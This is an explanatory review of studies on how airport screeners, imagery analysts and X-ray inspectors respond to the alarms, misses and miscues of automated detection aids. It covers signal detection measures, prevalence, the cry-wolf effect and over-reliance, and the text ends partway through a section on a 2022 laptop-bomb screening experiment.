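# How well people catch the errors of automated aids in security screening, satellite imagery and X-ray inspection

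## The three jobs, their aids and the ways an aid can fail

Automated aids for visual inspection are programs that analyse an image and advise a person whether it contains a target, such as a bomb, a vehicle or a crack, and often where the target is. Airport baggage screeners, analysts of satellite and radar imagery, and inspectors who X-ray welds and castings all use them. The person is usually allowed to overrule the program, so the outcome depends on both, and both make mistakes. Researchers study how many of the program's errors people catch, and how much of its good advice they also reject.

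### One image, from search to the next pair of hands

The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999), an American review of explosives detection at airports, splits inspection into five functions: setup, presentation, search, decision and response. Setup means calibrating and maintaining the machine, and presentation means getting the right bag in front of it. Search means finding the places in the image that need a closer look, decision means judging whether any of them is a threat, and response is what happens to the bag next. Engineers had already applied this model to factory inspection and to checks of aircraft structures, so it fits the other jobs fairly well. Designers can give each function to a person, a machine or occasionally both.

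A cabin-baggage screener sees one X-ray image per bag, or two from viewpoints about 90 degrees apart on the multi-view machines common at modern airports. The screener has to look for many kinds of item. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) lists guns, knives, homemade bombs, self-defence sprays and electric shock devices, and notes that many objects look very different in an X-ray image than they do in the hand. The screener searches the image, identifies the objects in it and decides whether the bag is harmless or needs a secondary search. A bag that the screener clears goes back to its owner. In a secondary search, a colleague swabs the bag for traces of explosive or opens it, and can usually tell whether it is harmless.

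The established aid at this checkpoint is an explosives detection system, which "analyses cabin bags and trays for the presence of explosive material", according to *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)*, the Department for Transport's list of approved equipment in Britain. The system draws a red frame around any area that may contain explosive, so it does part of the screener's searching, but only for bombs. Screeners and the software rely on different evidence. A homemade bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and a charge, usually with wires between them, and trained screeners know that pattern well. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that these parts are often hard to make out inside a laptop. The software looks for the explosive material in the charge, which may still be detectable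 when the wiring is well hidden.

Some airports use on-screen alarm resolution, in which the screener judges the object in the red frame and may dismiss the alarm. Others use automated decision, in which every bag that triggers an alarm goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks.

An analyst of satellite or radar imagery searches a wider area than a baggage screener, for targets that are less clearly defined. One scene may cover a whole port, seen from above, and contain no targets or dozens, some only a few pixels across. The analyst searches the scene, identifies each candidate as precisely as possible (a vehicle, then perhaps a truck, then perhaps a particular model of launcher) and decides what to report, giving a location and often a level of confidence. Radar images are harder still to interpret because they record reflected microwaves, so a vehicle appears as a cluster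 of bright spots that changes with the viewing angle. The aid in this job, usually called automatic target recognition, marks candidate objects and in some systems also names them, so it can help with recognition as well as search. The report may go to a senior analyst, a military planner or a relief coordinator after an earthquake, and many of these readers will not open the image. A screener can open a suspicious bag, but checking a doubtful object in a satellite or radar image takes another image, another sensor or someone on the ground.

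An industrial X-ray inspector examines one part at a time, such as a weld or casting, for cracks, pores and foreign material. Recognition here means telling a flaw from a harmless mark, such as a scratch on the film or a change in thickness. The decision usually follows a written standard that allows pores below a certain size. The aid marks suspect regions and may measure them, which reduces the inspector's searching and the arithmetic needed for the decision. The part then goes to assembly, repair or scrap, sometimes after a second inspector has checked it. In many plants, flaws are far more common than bombs are in luggage, which greatly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct.

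### Counting what the aid gets right

The scoring terms come from signal detection theory, which began with radar operators and sorts every yes-or-no judgement into one of four outcomes. For example, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave airport screeners 534 test images of cabin bags and a simulated explosives detection system. The system's results on bombs were as follows.

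| | Bomb in the bag | No bomb in the bag | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives an alarm | 48 hits | 32 false alarms | 80 |
| Aid gives no alarm | 16 misses | 438 correct silences | 454 |
| All bags | 64 | 470 | 534 |

The hit rate is 48 out of 64, or 75%. The false alarm rate is 32 out of 470, or about 7%. Neither figure means much alone, since an aid that alarmed on every bag would have a perfect hit rate. Sensitivity, written d′, combines them, and would be zero for an aid that guessed. Chavaillaz and colleagues give the formula as z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For this aid, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.07) is roughly −1.5, so d′ is about 2.2.

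The formula separates sensitivity, which is how well a detector tells bombs from cheese, from how readily it raises an alarm. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the threshold of this same aid until it catches 90% of bombs. If its sensitivity stays at 2.2 and the usual assumptions of the theory hold, its false alarm rate rises from 7% to about 19%. The aid catches more bombs only because it raises an alarm more often.

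that the change adds come with about 23 harmless bags for someone to check.

The published figures for real equipment seem to reflect a similar trade-off. Huegli and colleagues report hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% for multi-view explosives detection systems of the European standard C2, citing *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018). If the lower hit rate goes with the lower false alarm rate, and the higher with the higher, d′ is about 2.2 for the lower pair and 2.1 for the higher, as it would be for nearly the same detector at two settings. These rates are for the machine alone. In 1999 the National Research Council complained that the US aviation regulator certified only the equipment, not the equipment and operator together, and that the two together sometimes performed well below what the machine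 could do by itself.

Compliance and reliance measure how often the operator follows the aid's advice. Compliance is the share of images with an alarm on which the operator reports a target, and reliance is the share of images without an alarm on which the operator reports none. If a screener stops 60 of the 80 bags with an alarm in the table, compliance is 75%. If the same screener passes 440 of the 454 bags without one, reliance is 97%.

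High compliance does not necessarily mean good performance, because it includes following both true and false alarms, and the right level depends on what is in the bags. If an aid raised alarms on 48 bombs and 32 harmless bags, a faultless screener would comply 60% of the time. If each of those 32 bags instead held a gun or knife outside the red frame, the same screener would comply 100% of the time, because every bag with an alarm would need to be stopped.

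### False alarms, misses and miscues

That last case is a miscue, in which the aid marks a harmless object while the real target lies elsewhere in the image. A false alarm in the strict sense falls on an image with no target, and a miss leaves a target unmarked. The table of counts does not list miscues separately. Huegli and colleagues designed their experiment around this omission. Three groups of screeners used aids with identical hit and false alarm rates for bombs, which would look the same on a manufacturer's data sheet. In one group, all 32 wrong alarms were on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere, and in the third they were split evenly between the two kinds of bag.

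Each kind of error requires a different response from the screener. After a false alarm, the screener can examine the marked object and reject it. After a miss, no object is marked, so the screener can find the bomb only by searching independently. After a miscue, the screener has to reject the marked object and then keep searching as if the frame had never appeared. The National Research Council warned that a known false alarm could be a deliberate diversion from a smaller real threat in the same bag.

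Miscues can also occur without an adversary. If an explosives detection system alarms on 6–20% of bags without explosives, and a knife in the bag doesn't change that rate, then 6 to 20 of every 100 bags with a knife will have a red frame around something other than the knife.

Only an aid that marks a location can miscue. Some aids in laboratory studies warn only that the bag as a whole contains a target, and such a warning can be right for the wrong reason without anyone knowing. Studies also differ in which errors the aid makes. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, the aid never missed a target, so participants had no misses to catch. A C2 machine at an airport, by contrast, would miss 10–25% of bombs.

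*Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013), a review that covers many kinds of automation, divides the work of catching such errors into detecting, understanding and correcting them. For example, if the software puts a red frame round a block of cheese, the screener detects the error by recognising the cheese. Understanding the error means knowing that the software responds to material properties in which some foods resemble explosives. Correcting it means dismissing the alarm and finishing the search of the bag.

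A person can do one of these and fail at the next. A screener who recognises the cheese and then waves the bag through has detected the error but may still miss the knife beside it. A poor explanation causes problems later, because someone who concludes that the machine "always does that with cheese" has a reason to dismiss the next alarm on something that only looks like cheese. The National Research Council lists this assumption, that a familiar material set off the alarm, among the possible causes of a wrongly dismissed alarm.

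### What an alarm means when bombs are rare

Suppose that one bag in 10,000 contains a bomb. This figure is invented and surely far too high for a real airport, where Huegli and colleagues call the true prevalence of prohibited articles "extremely low". Suppose also that the aid has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 6%, a favourable reading of the published ranges. In 10,000 bags, it will find 0.8 bombs on average and miss 0.2. It will also raise false alarms on 6% of the 9,999 harmless bags, or about 600 bags, so about one alarm in 750 will be for a real bomb.

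That proportion is the positive predictive value, which CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of a Zurich research centre for airport security, defines as the probability of a target being present when the automation alarms. Several studies that the newsletter cites found that operators comply more when it is higher. It depends on prevalence as much as on the aid. Here is the same aid, with the same 80% and 6%, on 10,000 bags at four levels of prevalence:

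| Bags with a bomb | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Aid correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 300 | 93% | 87% |
| 12% | 960 | 528 | 65% | 92% |
| 4% | 320 | 576 | 36% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 600 | 0.13% | 94% |

The top row matches laboratory tests in which half the images contain a target, as in the work of Chavaillaz and colleagues. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 12% of the images contained bombs. At airports, prohibited articles of all kinds appear in 2–4% of images, but only because airports insert stored threat images into pictures of real bags and send covert testers through the checkpoint. From the top row to the bottom, the aid's overall accuracy rises, but its alarms become very weak evidence of a bomb.

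This is why "90% accurate" is such an uninformative description of an aid. The aid in the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%. With bombs in 4.2% of the images, it was right 90% of the time, but only about 27% of its alarms were true. An aid that never alarmed would have been right on almost 96% of the same images and found no bombs.

The alarm is still useful, even though most alarms are false. In the example with one bomb in 10,000 bags, an alarm raises the chance of a bomb about thirteenfold, to 1 in 750, and silence lowers it to about 1 in 47,000. A screener who dismisses every alarm will be right nearly every time but will lose the whole benefit of the machine.

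### Computed tomography and learned detectors

The published rates describe multi-view machines, which airports are replacing with computed tomography (CT) scanners. CT scanners combine X-ray measurements from many angles into a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had installed 1,162 of them at 296 airports by 6 July 2026, according to Afar's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*. Screeners in those lanes get a better image, but the bags are fuller because passengers leave laptops and liquids packed.

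3D imaging probably helps screeners. CASRA lists a 2025 paper by Latscha and colleagues that reports better detection of bombs in hold baggage with 3D than with 2D imaging when image quality is the same. *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018) concluded that screeners used to 2D images could match their old detection performance on 3D images without extensive training. CT also allows better automated detection of explosives, according to *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, 2018).

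A larger change is that the aid now looks for more than explosives. Detectors for guns and knives, which rely on shape rather than the material properties used to detect explosives, were still on trial at airports in 2019. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) now keeps a public list of approved "automated prohibited items detection systems" (APIDS). The July edition from ECAC (2026) includes software from the company SeeTrue, with a first notification date in January 2026. The manufacturer Smiths Detection followed in April, according to an earlier edition. Frankfurt Airport runs such software on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals, and security staff make the final decision on what it flags, as Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* reported in January 2026. This software can put a frame around a knife that an explosives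 detector would leave unmarked, but screeners must still find any items outside its list themselves.

Some of the new approvals go further and allow people to view only the bags on which the software has alarmed. The Smiths Detection software is approved for such "alarm-only screening workflows", according to Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. SeeTrue (2026) announced that the TSA had tried its version, "image on alarm only", in a field assessment at Nashville International Airport. The vendor's press release gives no hit or false alarm rate.

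Under that arrangement, reliance is 100% by rule, because screeners never see the bags that don't set off an alarm and so can't disagree with the software about them. At the rates in the earlier example, screeners would look at about 600 images instead of 10,000, and any bomb the software missed would get through without anyone looking for it.

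## False alarms, and true alarms that screeners dismiss

In on-screen alarm resolution, a screener who dismisses an alarm is nearly always right. But after dismissing hundreds of false alarms, a screener may also dismiss a true one. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

False alarms are common partly because designers usually choose a low alarm threshold. According to the National Academies, the TSA's emphasis on high detection has led to an abundance of false alarms in American checked-baggage scanners. With each false alarm, screeners learn that a red frame usually means little, and they come to need stronger evidence in the image before they stop a marked bag.

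False alarms do less harm when screeners can judge the marked object well by eye. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers could not see the flock from where they were. If they could have, they would have needed only a glance to dismiss each false alarm, and they would have seen the wolf when it came.

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a screener at first stops 20% of the harmless bags that the aid marks, but only 5% after a few months of false alarms. If the bombs in marked bags are easy to recognise (a d′ of 3 for the screener's own judgement), the share of them that the screener stops falls from 98% to 91%. If the bombs look much like food (a d′ of 1), it falls from 56% to 26%. The screener has become equally strict in both cases, but this causes many more additional misses when the bombs are hard to recognise.

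Air traffic controllers seem to be in an easier position than screeners. Their software warns them when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) that some people have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for aircraft collisions. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the same group examined radar tracks around 497 warnings from live operations and judged 47% of them false. At facilities with more false warnings, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond to them, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the warning came, presumably because they could already see the conflict on the radar screen. The study compared workplaces and was not an experiment,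 and a warning that is right about half the time is much better than most explosives alarms. Still, it shows that professionals can cope with many false alarms when they can clearly see what the alarm is warning them about.

### Three aids and a lump of explosive

Baggage screeners recognize some bombs more easily than others. Hügli (spelled Huegli in the later experiments), Merks and Schwaninger (2020) used this difference to study 122 airport screeners in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. The screeners searched simulated two-view images for guns, knives, complete homemade bombs and bare explosives. A bare explosive lacks the other bomb parts that trained screeners look for, and it often looks like a harmless organic mass. Screeners still need to catch it because a passenger could add the other parts after the checkpoint.

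The researchers developed three versions of the simulated aid after discussions with aviation authorities, and all three marked both kinds of explosive. CASRA's account of the study gives their rates. The standard version imitated the multi-view machines then in use. The strict version had a higher threshold. The argument for it was that a hit rate of 60% might be enough to deter attackers, who have often avoided methods with a high risk of being caught, and that an airport could check every marked bag for traces of explosive without slowing the queue. The part-time version was the standard aid switched on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk.

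| Aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Alarms that are true | Correct overall | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 30% | about 80% | 28% |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 50% | about 92% | 48% |
| Part-time | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 30% | about 89% | 32% |

The d′ values follow from the hit and false alarm rates. The overall accuracies are estimates that assume that 8–9% of the images contain explosives, roughly the share that the other columns imply. The part-time aid misses four in five explosives, yet its estimated accuracy is higher than the standard aid's. This illustrates why Hügli and colleagues conclude that d′ and positive predictive value together describe an aid better than accuracy does.

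The screeners found 79–88% of complete bombs whichever aid they had, even when the aid marked only 21% of them. They were confident in these judgements, and the aid helped them little.

Bare explosives were harder to detect, and screeners were less sure of themselves. The standard and strict aids raised detection substantially, but in both groups the screeners still found a smaller share of the bare explosives than their aid had marked. Those with the standard aid ignored about half of its true alarms on bare explosives. If the aid marks 86 out of 100 bare explosives, the screener stops about 43 because of the alarm and lets about 43 through with a red frame around them. Hättenschwiler and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2018 with older machines that showed a single view.

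Screeners with the standard aid also dismissed most of its false alarms. Although the aid marked 20% of harmless bags, they stopped about as many harmless bags as screeners whose aid marked only 5%. With every version, the final false alarm rate was only a little higher than without an aid. Dismissing alarms helps keep queues short, but it risks letting an explosive through.

In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 32 of the aid's 80 alarms were false, but screeners could still recognise bombs they had been trained to recognise. All the explosives were parts of complete bombs, and screeners found 90–93% of them, while the aid detected 75%. Screeners also followed correct alarms far more often than incorrect ones.

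Screeners dismiss true alarms more often on difficult targets partly because, once they have recognized the easy targets, a smaller share of the remaining alarms are true. Out of 100 alarms from the standard aid, 30 are true. If half of those mark complete bombs and the screener recognizes all of them at once, 15 of the remaining 85 alarms are true. An alarm on an organic lump then has about an 18% chance of being true, rather than 30%. The even split is an assumption, but any split would lower the chance.

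### False alarms that look like threats

False alarms also differ in how convincing they are. A frame around a pair of socks is easier to dismiss than one around something shaped like a gun. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020), in *Some cues are more equal than others*, tested this with 120 psychology students, who searched greyscale X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of the 256 test images contained one. When the aid judged an object suspicious, it put a red frame around it and displayed "Target". Otherwise, it displayed "No target" in green.

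For half the students, every false alarm was on an object shaped somewhat like a weapon, such as a roller support that could pass for a gun. For the others, the false alarms were on objects such as a plastic box. Half of each group had an aid that was right on 72% of images, and the other half had one that was right on 91%. Each aid made as many misses as false alarms, which works out at 36 false alarms for the less accurate aid and 12 for the more accurate one.

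Students did worse when the false alarms looked like weapons. Their d′ averaged 2.14, compared with 2.57 when the false alarms were unconvincing, and they complied with 79% of alarms instead of 70%. One sentence in the abstract reverses this result, linking lower performance and higher compliance to implausible cues. But the averages in the results clearly show that plausible cues did more harm, which fits the abstract's closing call for training against them.

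The paper also reports response bias, which is how readily people say "target". The averages for bias and d′ together imply that students with weapon-like false alarms found roughly 90% of the weapons and wrongly stopped about 19% of harmless bags, compared with about 87% and 7% for students with unconvincing false alarms. (The results text describes the bias backwards, but the paper's formula and compliance figures support this reading.) The weapon-like false alarms seem to have led to more needless stops but not more missed weapons. The higher compliance of students who saw them was largely agreement with the aid when it was wrong.

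This is almost the reverse of what happened with bare explosives. Half of the students' images contained a weapon and most of their aid's alarms were correct, so they followed the aid when they were unsure. The professional screeners, whose aid gave mostly false alarms, often cleared the bag when they were unsure. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but a doubtful object can evidently lead to either kind of error, and how often the alarms are correct could plausibly explain which one people make.

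Making the false alarms unconvincing raised d′ by 0.43, while replacing the poorer aid with the better one raised it by only 0.25, from 2.23 to 2.48. Chavaillaz and colleagues warn designers that a more capable detector may leave the screener with harder decisions, because its remaining errors are all reasonable ones. The size of this effect at an airport is hard to predict. In a pilot study, people rated the weapon-like objects at only 0.40 on a plausibility scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for the others, so even the "plausible" ones were not very convincing. A block of food that resembles explosive might be much more convincing.

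The students also noticed which aid they had. They underestimated the 91% aid by about 20 percentage points and the 72% aid by about 10, so their estimates differed by about 9 points when the real difference was 19. They complied with 82% of the better aid's alarms and 67% of the poorer aid's.

Before they started, half of the students read an additional explanation that the software could mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two looked alike. The explanation had no measurable effect on d′, and it slowed students down. Those who read it took 1.59 seconds to report a target, compared with 1.37 for the others, and with the poorer aid they took 4.50 seconds instead of 3.54 to decide that an image was harmless. Its only benefit was that students who had the poorer aid and unconvincing false alarms rated their mental workload lower. The explanation was short and came without examples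 of wrongly marked objects, so the result is stronger evidence against this particular text than against teaching people about an aid's weaknesses in general.

### Crying wolf, or playing the odds

Screeners' dismissals of alarms may be sensible. A screener who has worked out that seven alarms in ten are false, and who cannot tell what the marked lump is, would be right more often than not to clear it. The phrase "cry wolf" suggests instead that the fault lies with the screener, whose trust in the aid has been worn away by false alarms. If screeners are in fact responding to how often the alarms are false, urging them to trust the aid more would mean asking them to believe it is more reliable than it is.

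If the screener has only the alarm to go on, whether clearing the bag is sensible depends on how bad a missed bomb is compared with a needless search. At a predictive value of 0.3, there are seven false alarms for every three true ones, so stopping every marked bag is the better policy if a missed bomb is more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless search. Someone who only wants to give as many correct answers as possible treats the two errors as equally bad and should dismiss these alarms. At a predictive value of 0.5, stopping and clearing the marked bags would give that person equally many correct answers.

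At a real airport, an alarm is far less likely to be true, and a miss matters far more. With the earlier invented figure of one true alarm in 750, a search is worthwhile if missing a bomb is more than 749 times as bad as opening a harmless bag, which it surely is. But an airport can search only so many bags, and CASRA calls sending 20% of all bags to secondary search impractical. Dismissing a doubtful alarm is therefore reasonable for a screener who is trying to be right or to keep the belt moving, but much harder to defend for one who is trying to keep explosives off aircraft. The section on combining the aid's advice with the image discusses how an ideal operator would weigh them.

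The three aids in the 2020 experiment allow a partial test of the two accounts. For both the standard and part-time aids, 30% of alarms were true, but the standard aid raised false alarms four times as often. Compliance was nearly the same, at 28% for the standard aid and 32% for the part-time aid. The strict aid raised false alarms as often as the part-time aid, but 50% of its alarms were true, and compliance was 48%. Screeners therefore seem to have responded to the share of alarms that were true, and hardly at all to the number of false ones. If annoyance were the cause of low compliance, compliance should have been much lower with the standard aid than with either of the others.

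However, some of this pattern comes from how compliance is measured. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners who viewed electronics separately from the bag followed 58% of true alarms on bombs hidden in the devices and 13% of false alarms. A screener who followed alarms at those rates would comply with about 27% of all alarms at a predictive value of 0.3 and about 36% at 0.5, only because more of the alarms would be true. That would account for about half of the difference between the strict aid and the other two. The rest looks like a real change in willingness to follow an alarm, though this estimate is rough because the rates come from another experiment.

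Trust ratings do not support lost trust as an explanation for the dismissals either. Among the 59 screeners who filled in the trust questionnaire in 2022, the correlation between trust and compliance was −0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero. The students in the study by Chavaillaz and colleagues complied much more with the better aid but reported no more trust in it. Both teams used the same questionnaire, and it may miss the kind of trust that matters, but if lost trust explains the dismissals, it should be measurable.

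Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, report a result consistent with the more charitable account. Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alerting system warned them of nearby traffic. When the system gave more false alerts, the pilots complied less and tracked better, apparently because they gave less attention to the poor alerts and had more for tracking. The result isn't decisive, since pilots who had simply lost faith in the system would free up the same attention.

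Overall compliance does not show how well screeners tell true alarms from false ones. The rates of 28%, 32% and 48% are close to the predictive values of 30%, 30% and 50%. A screener who recognised every true alarm and dismissed every false one would produce such a match, leaving aside guns and knives elsewhere in the bag. Where the predictive value is 30%, so would a screener who followed 30% of alarms at random. Hügli and colleagues could rule out pure chance because their screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones, and the missed explosives rule out perfection, but the compliance rates are consistent with any level of skill in between.

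Separate figures for true and false alarms, on targets of the same difficulty, would be more informative. A screener who takes into account how often alarms are false still examines the marked object but needs stronger evidence to accept the alarm, so compliance with true and false alarms should both fall while d′ on marked images stays the same. A screener who has stopped paying attention should have a lower d′ on those images, probably with quick dismissals and few glances at the frame. The 58% and 13% from 2022 show that screeners were at least looking, but measuring the effect of false alarms would require the same figures from aids that differ only in their false alarm rate.

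If the cry-wolf account is right, the order of the alarms should matter too. Researchers could tell screeners the true odds that an alarm is correct, hold those odds fixed, and check whether screeners dismiss more alarms after an unlucky run of false ones. Screeners who believe the stated odds and act on them should not. Researchers could also raise the penalty for missing a bomb without changing the aid. Screeners who act on the odds would then stop more marked bags, while those who had begun to ignore the frames would have little reason to change.

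How much airports gain from better machines depends partly on whether screeners judge alarms by how often they are true. Even with inserted threat images and covert tests, only about 1–2% of the images a screener sees contain real or simulated explosives. If the standard aid performed as usual on these images, only 4–8% of its alarms would be true, compared with 30% in the experiment. CASRA expects computed tomography to bring false alarm rates below 5%. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, 14–25% of alarms would be true, and reaching 50% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.8–1.6%. Fewer false alarms would save screeners time, but screeners who judge alarms this way would still have good reason to doubt most alarms on objects they cannot identify. Hügli and colleagues therefore want screeners to have clear instructions whenever fewer than half of alarms are true.

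## Threats the aid does not mark

When the aid misses a bomb, the screener has no red frame to consider, unlike a screener who dismisses a true alarm. If the screener also misses the bomb, the result is an omission error.

Some bombs that the aid does not mark are hard to see, and the same screener would have missed them without the aid. Yet researchers often attribute omission errors to over-reliance, meaning that the person took the lack of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find.

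### How silence could cause a miss

When the aid marks nothing, a person could stop searching sooner. They could also search just as thoroughly but demand more evidence before reporting a target. For example, a screener might notice a dense block beside a laptop's battery and be inclined to send the bag to secondary search, but then clear it because they assume the software would have marked an explosive.

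Either effect would lower the hit rate on unmarked targets, so hit rates alone cannot tell them apart. Other measurements can help:

| | Search ends sooner | Person demands more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked targets found | Fewer | Fewer |
| Unmarked harmless images stopped | Fewer, or no change | Fewer |
| Time to clear an unmarked image | Shorter | About the same |
| Eye movements | Cover less of the image and often never reach the target | Reach the target, and may rest on it, before the person clears the image |
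| Targets of a kind the aid does not look for | Fewer found | No change |

As with marked bombs, a screener who demands more evidence before stopping an image finds fewer bombs, even if they can tell bombs from harmless images as well as before. Suppose a screener with a d′ of 1.3 becomes stricter when the aid marks nothing, and stops 3% of harmless images instead of 9%. The share of bombs they find then falls from 48% to 28%.

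There is some evidence that people search less of an image when an aid reports no threat. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices used a mouse to uncover greyscale baggage images one small rectangle at a time, which recorded how much of each image they had looked at. In half of the trials, an aid announced "no threat" or "threat item" for the whole image. Without the aid, participants uncovered 22 percentage points more of the image when there was no target than when there was one. The difference was 18 points with the aid, because they stopped searching target-free images earlier. One participant uncovered no part of any target-free image while the aid was on.

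Rieger and colleagues had the aid miss only two targets per person, which is too few to tell whether the shorter searches caused omission errors. Their aid also covered both kinds of target the participants were looking for, guns and knives. By contrast, an explosives detection system does not detect knives, so a screener still has a reason to search the whole bag when it gives no alarm.

Eye tracking would be a more direct test. It can record how soon and for how long people look at a target, and how much of the image they cover. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, reports that even in medicine few studies have measured how an aid's marks change these things. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers searching for a target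 in visual noise. For some of them, an aid marked 75% of targets and 10% of distractors. Huegli and colleagues cite this work as showing that people mainly inspect the marked areas. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment with airport security officers on the automatic marking of guns and knives. The findings were to follow once the analysis was complete.

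### Bombs inside laptops and kettles

The most detailed figures on unmarked bombs come from a 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues. They wanted to know whether passengers could leave laptops and other electronics in their bags at airports with an explosives detection system. They tested 100 screeners from one international airport but excluded two who had accidentally received the same participant number. About half the screeners had less than a year's experience.

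Every bomb, gun and knife in the test was inside an electronic device. Half the devices were notebook computers, and the rest were objects such as speakerphones and kettles. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups. The unaided group saw the devices in trays. The tray group also saw them in trays but had an aid, and the bag group had an aid and saw them inside packed bags.

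Each screener judged 384 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Of these, 16 contained bombs, 16 guns and 16 knives. The aid marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless devices, a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of about 9%. Screeners knew these rates and had practised on 56 images with feedback, but received none during the test.

| | Tray group | Bag group |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs missed | 42% | 54% |
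| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs missed | about 46% | about 61% |
| Marked harmless images stopped | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked harmless images stopped | 9% | 3% |

The third row follows from the first two, since there were three marked bombs for every unmarked one. Both groups did much worse than the aid alone, which missed 25%. Although screeners were more likely to miss an unmarked bomb, about two-thirds of the bombs they missed had a red frame. Sending every marked bag to secondary search, as Huegli and colleagues recommend, would catch these marked bombs but not the unmarked ones.

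The researchers had predicted the rise in omission errors from trays to bags. They argue that a screener who can see the bomb's parts will notice that the aid has missed it, while a screener looking into a crowded bag can't check the aid and accepts its result. They cite a 2009 dissertation by R. D. Spain, in which people doing a simulated military detection task said they noticed the aid's errors better when the images were clearer. They conclude that screeners missed most unmarked bombs because they relied too heavily on the aid.

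Screeners were still examining the images the aid left unmarked, since they cleared harmless ones more often than ones containing bombs. Huegli and colleagues don't accuse them of inattention, and call their high reliance on the aid apparently rational because nearly all unmarked images were free of bombs.

### Whether the silence was to blame

The 60% and 82% figures are the reliance rates on images with unmarked bombs. A screener who ignored the aid and failed to see the bomb would still count as having relied on it.

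The unaided group provides a partial check on how much the missing marks contributed to these misses. Huegli and colleagues plot its hit rate without printing the figure, but they report that it was significantly lower than the tray group's overall hit rate, which works out at about 54%. The unaided screeners therefore missed more than 46% of the bombs. If the unmarked bombs were as hard to detect as the others, the missing marks account for at most 14 percentage points of the tray group's 60% miss rate on unmarked bombs. They may account for none of it, because the unaided group could also have missed 60%.

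The false alarms are also evidence against over-reliance in the tray group, which seems to have stopped more unmarked harmless images than the unaided group did. If the lack of a mark had made these screeners demand more evidence, they should have stopped fewer. The aid nearly doubled the overall false alarm rate for devices in trays, which puts the unaided rate at roughly 5%, while the tray group stopped 9% of the harmless images that the aid did not mark. Both groups saw the same images. Perhaps the red frames on other devices kept the screeners thinking about bombs, but that is a guess.

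The results also do not suggest that screeners searched less with the aid. Screeners who gave up early should have cleared harmless images faster and missed more guns and knives, which the aid never marked in this test. Screeners with the aid found these weapons about as well as those without it, and knives were slightly easier to find in the bag group. Response times on harmless images did not differ reliably between the groups.

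Over-reliance is more plausible in the bag group, which stopped only 18% of the unmarked bombs and 3% of the unmarked harmless images, compared with 40% and 9% in the tray group. These rates give a d′ of about 1.0 for bags and 1.1 for trays, so the bag group seems to have been a little worse at telling bombs from harmless images and much stricter about what it would stop. We would expect this pattern if the bag group demanded more evidence before stopping an unmarked image.

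This reading has two difficulties. The bag group was also stricter when the aid gave an alarm, though the change was smaller, so some of the strictness probably came from the crowded images rather than the lack of an alarm. The harmless images also differed, because the researchers kept trays and bags equally common in the test by giving the bag group more harmless trays and the tray group more harmless bags. If a tray is easier to clear than a packed bag, the bag group would have had fewer false alarms for that reason alone.

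A larger problem is that no group screened devices in bags without the help of an aid. Earlier work cited by Huegli and colleagues found that prohibited items in electronics are harder to detect when the devices stay in the luggage. Unaided screeners might have missed 60% of these bombs or 80%, so the experiment cannot show whether the aid's failure to mark them had a large effect or almost none.

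### Four bombs per person

Each screener with an aid was shown only four bombs that the aid did not mark, making 256 encounters across the 64 screeners in the two aided groups. Everyone within a group saw the same few images, so testing more screeners would not show whether those images were typical. The confidence intervals, 54–66% for trays and 76–89% for bags, reflect the variation between screeners but not the chance that the chosen bombs were unusually easy or hard to detect.

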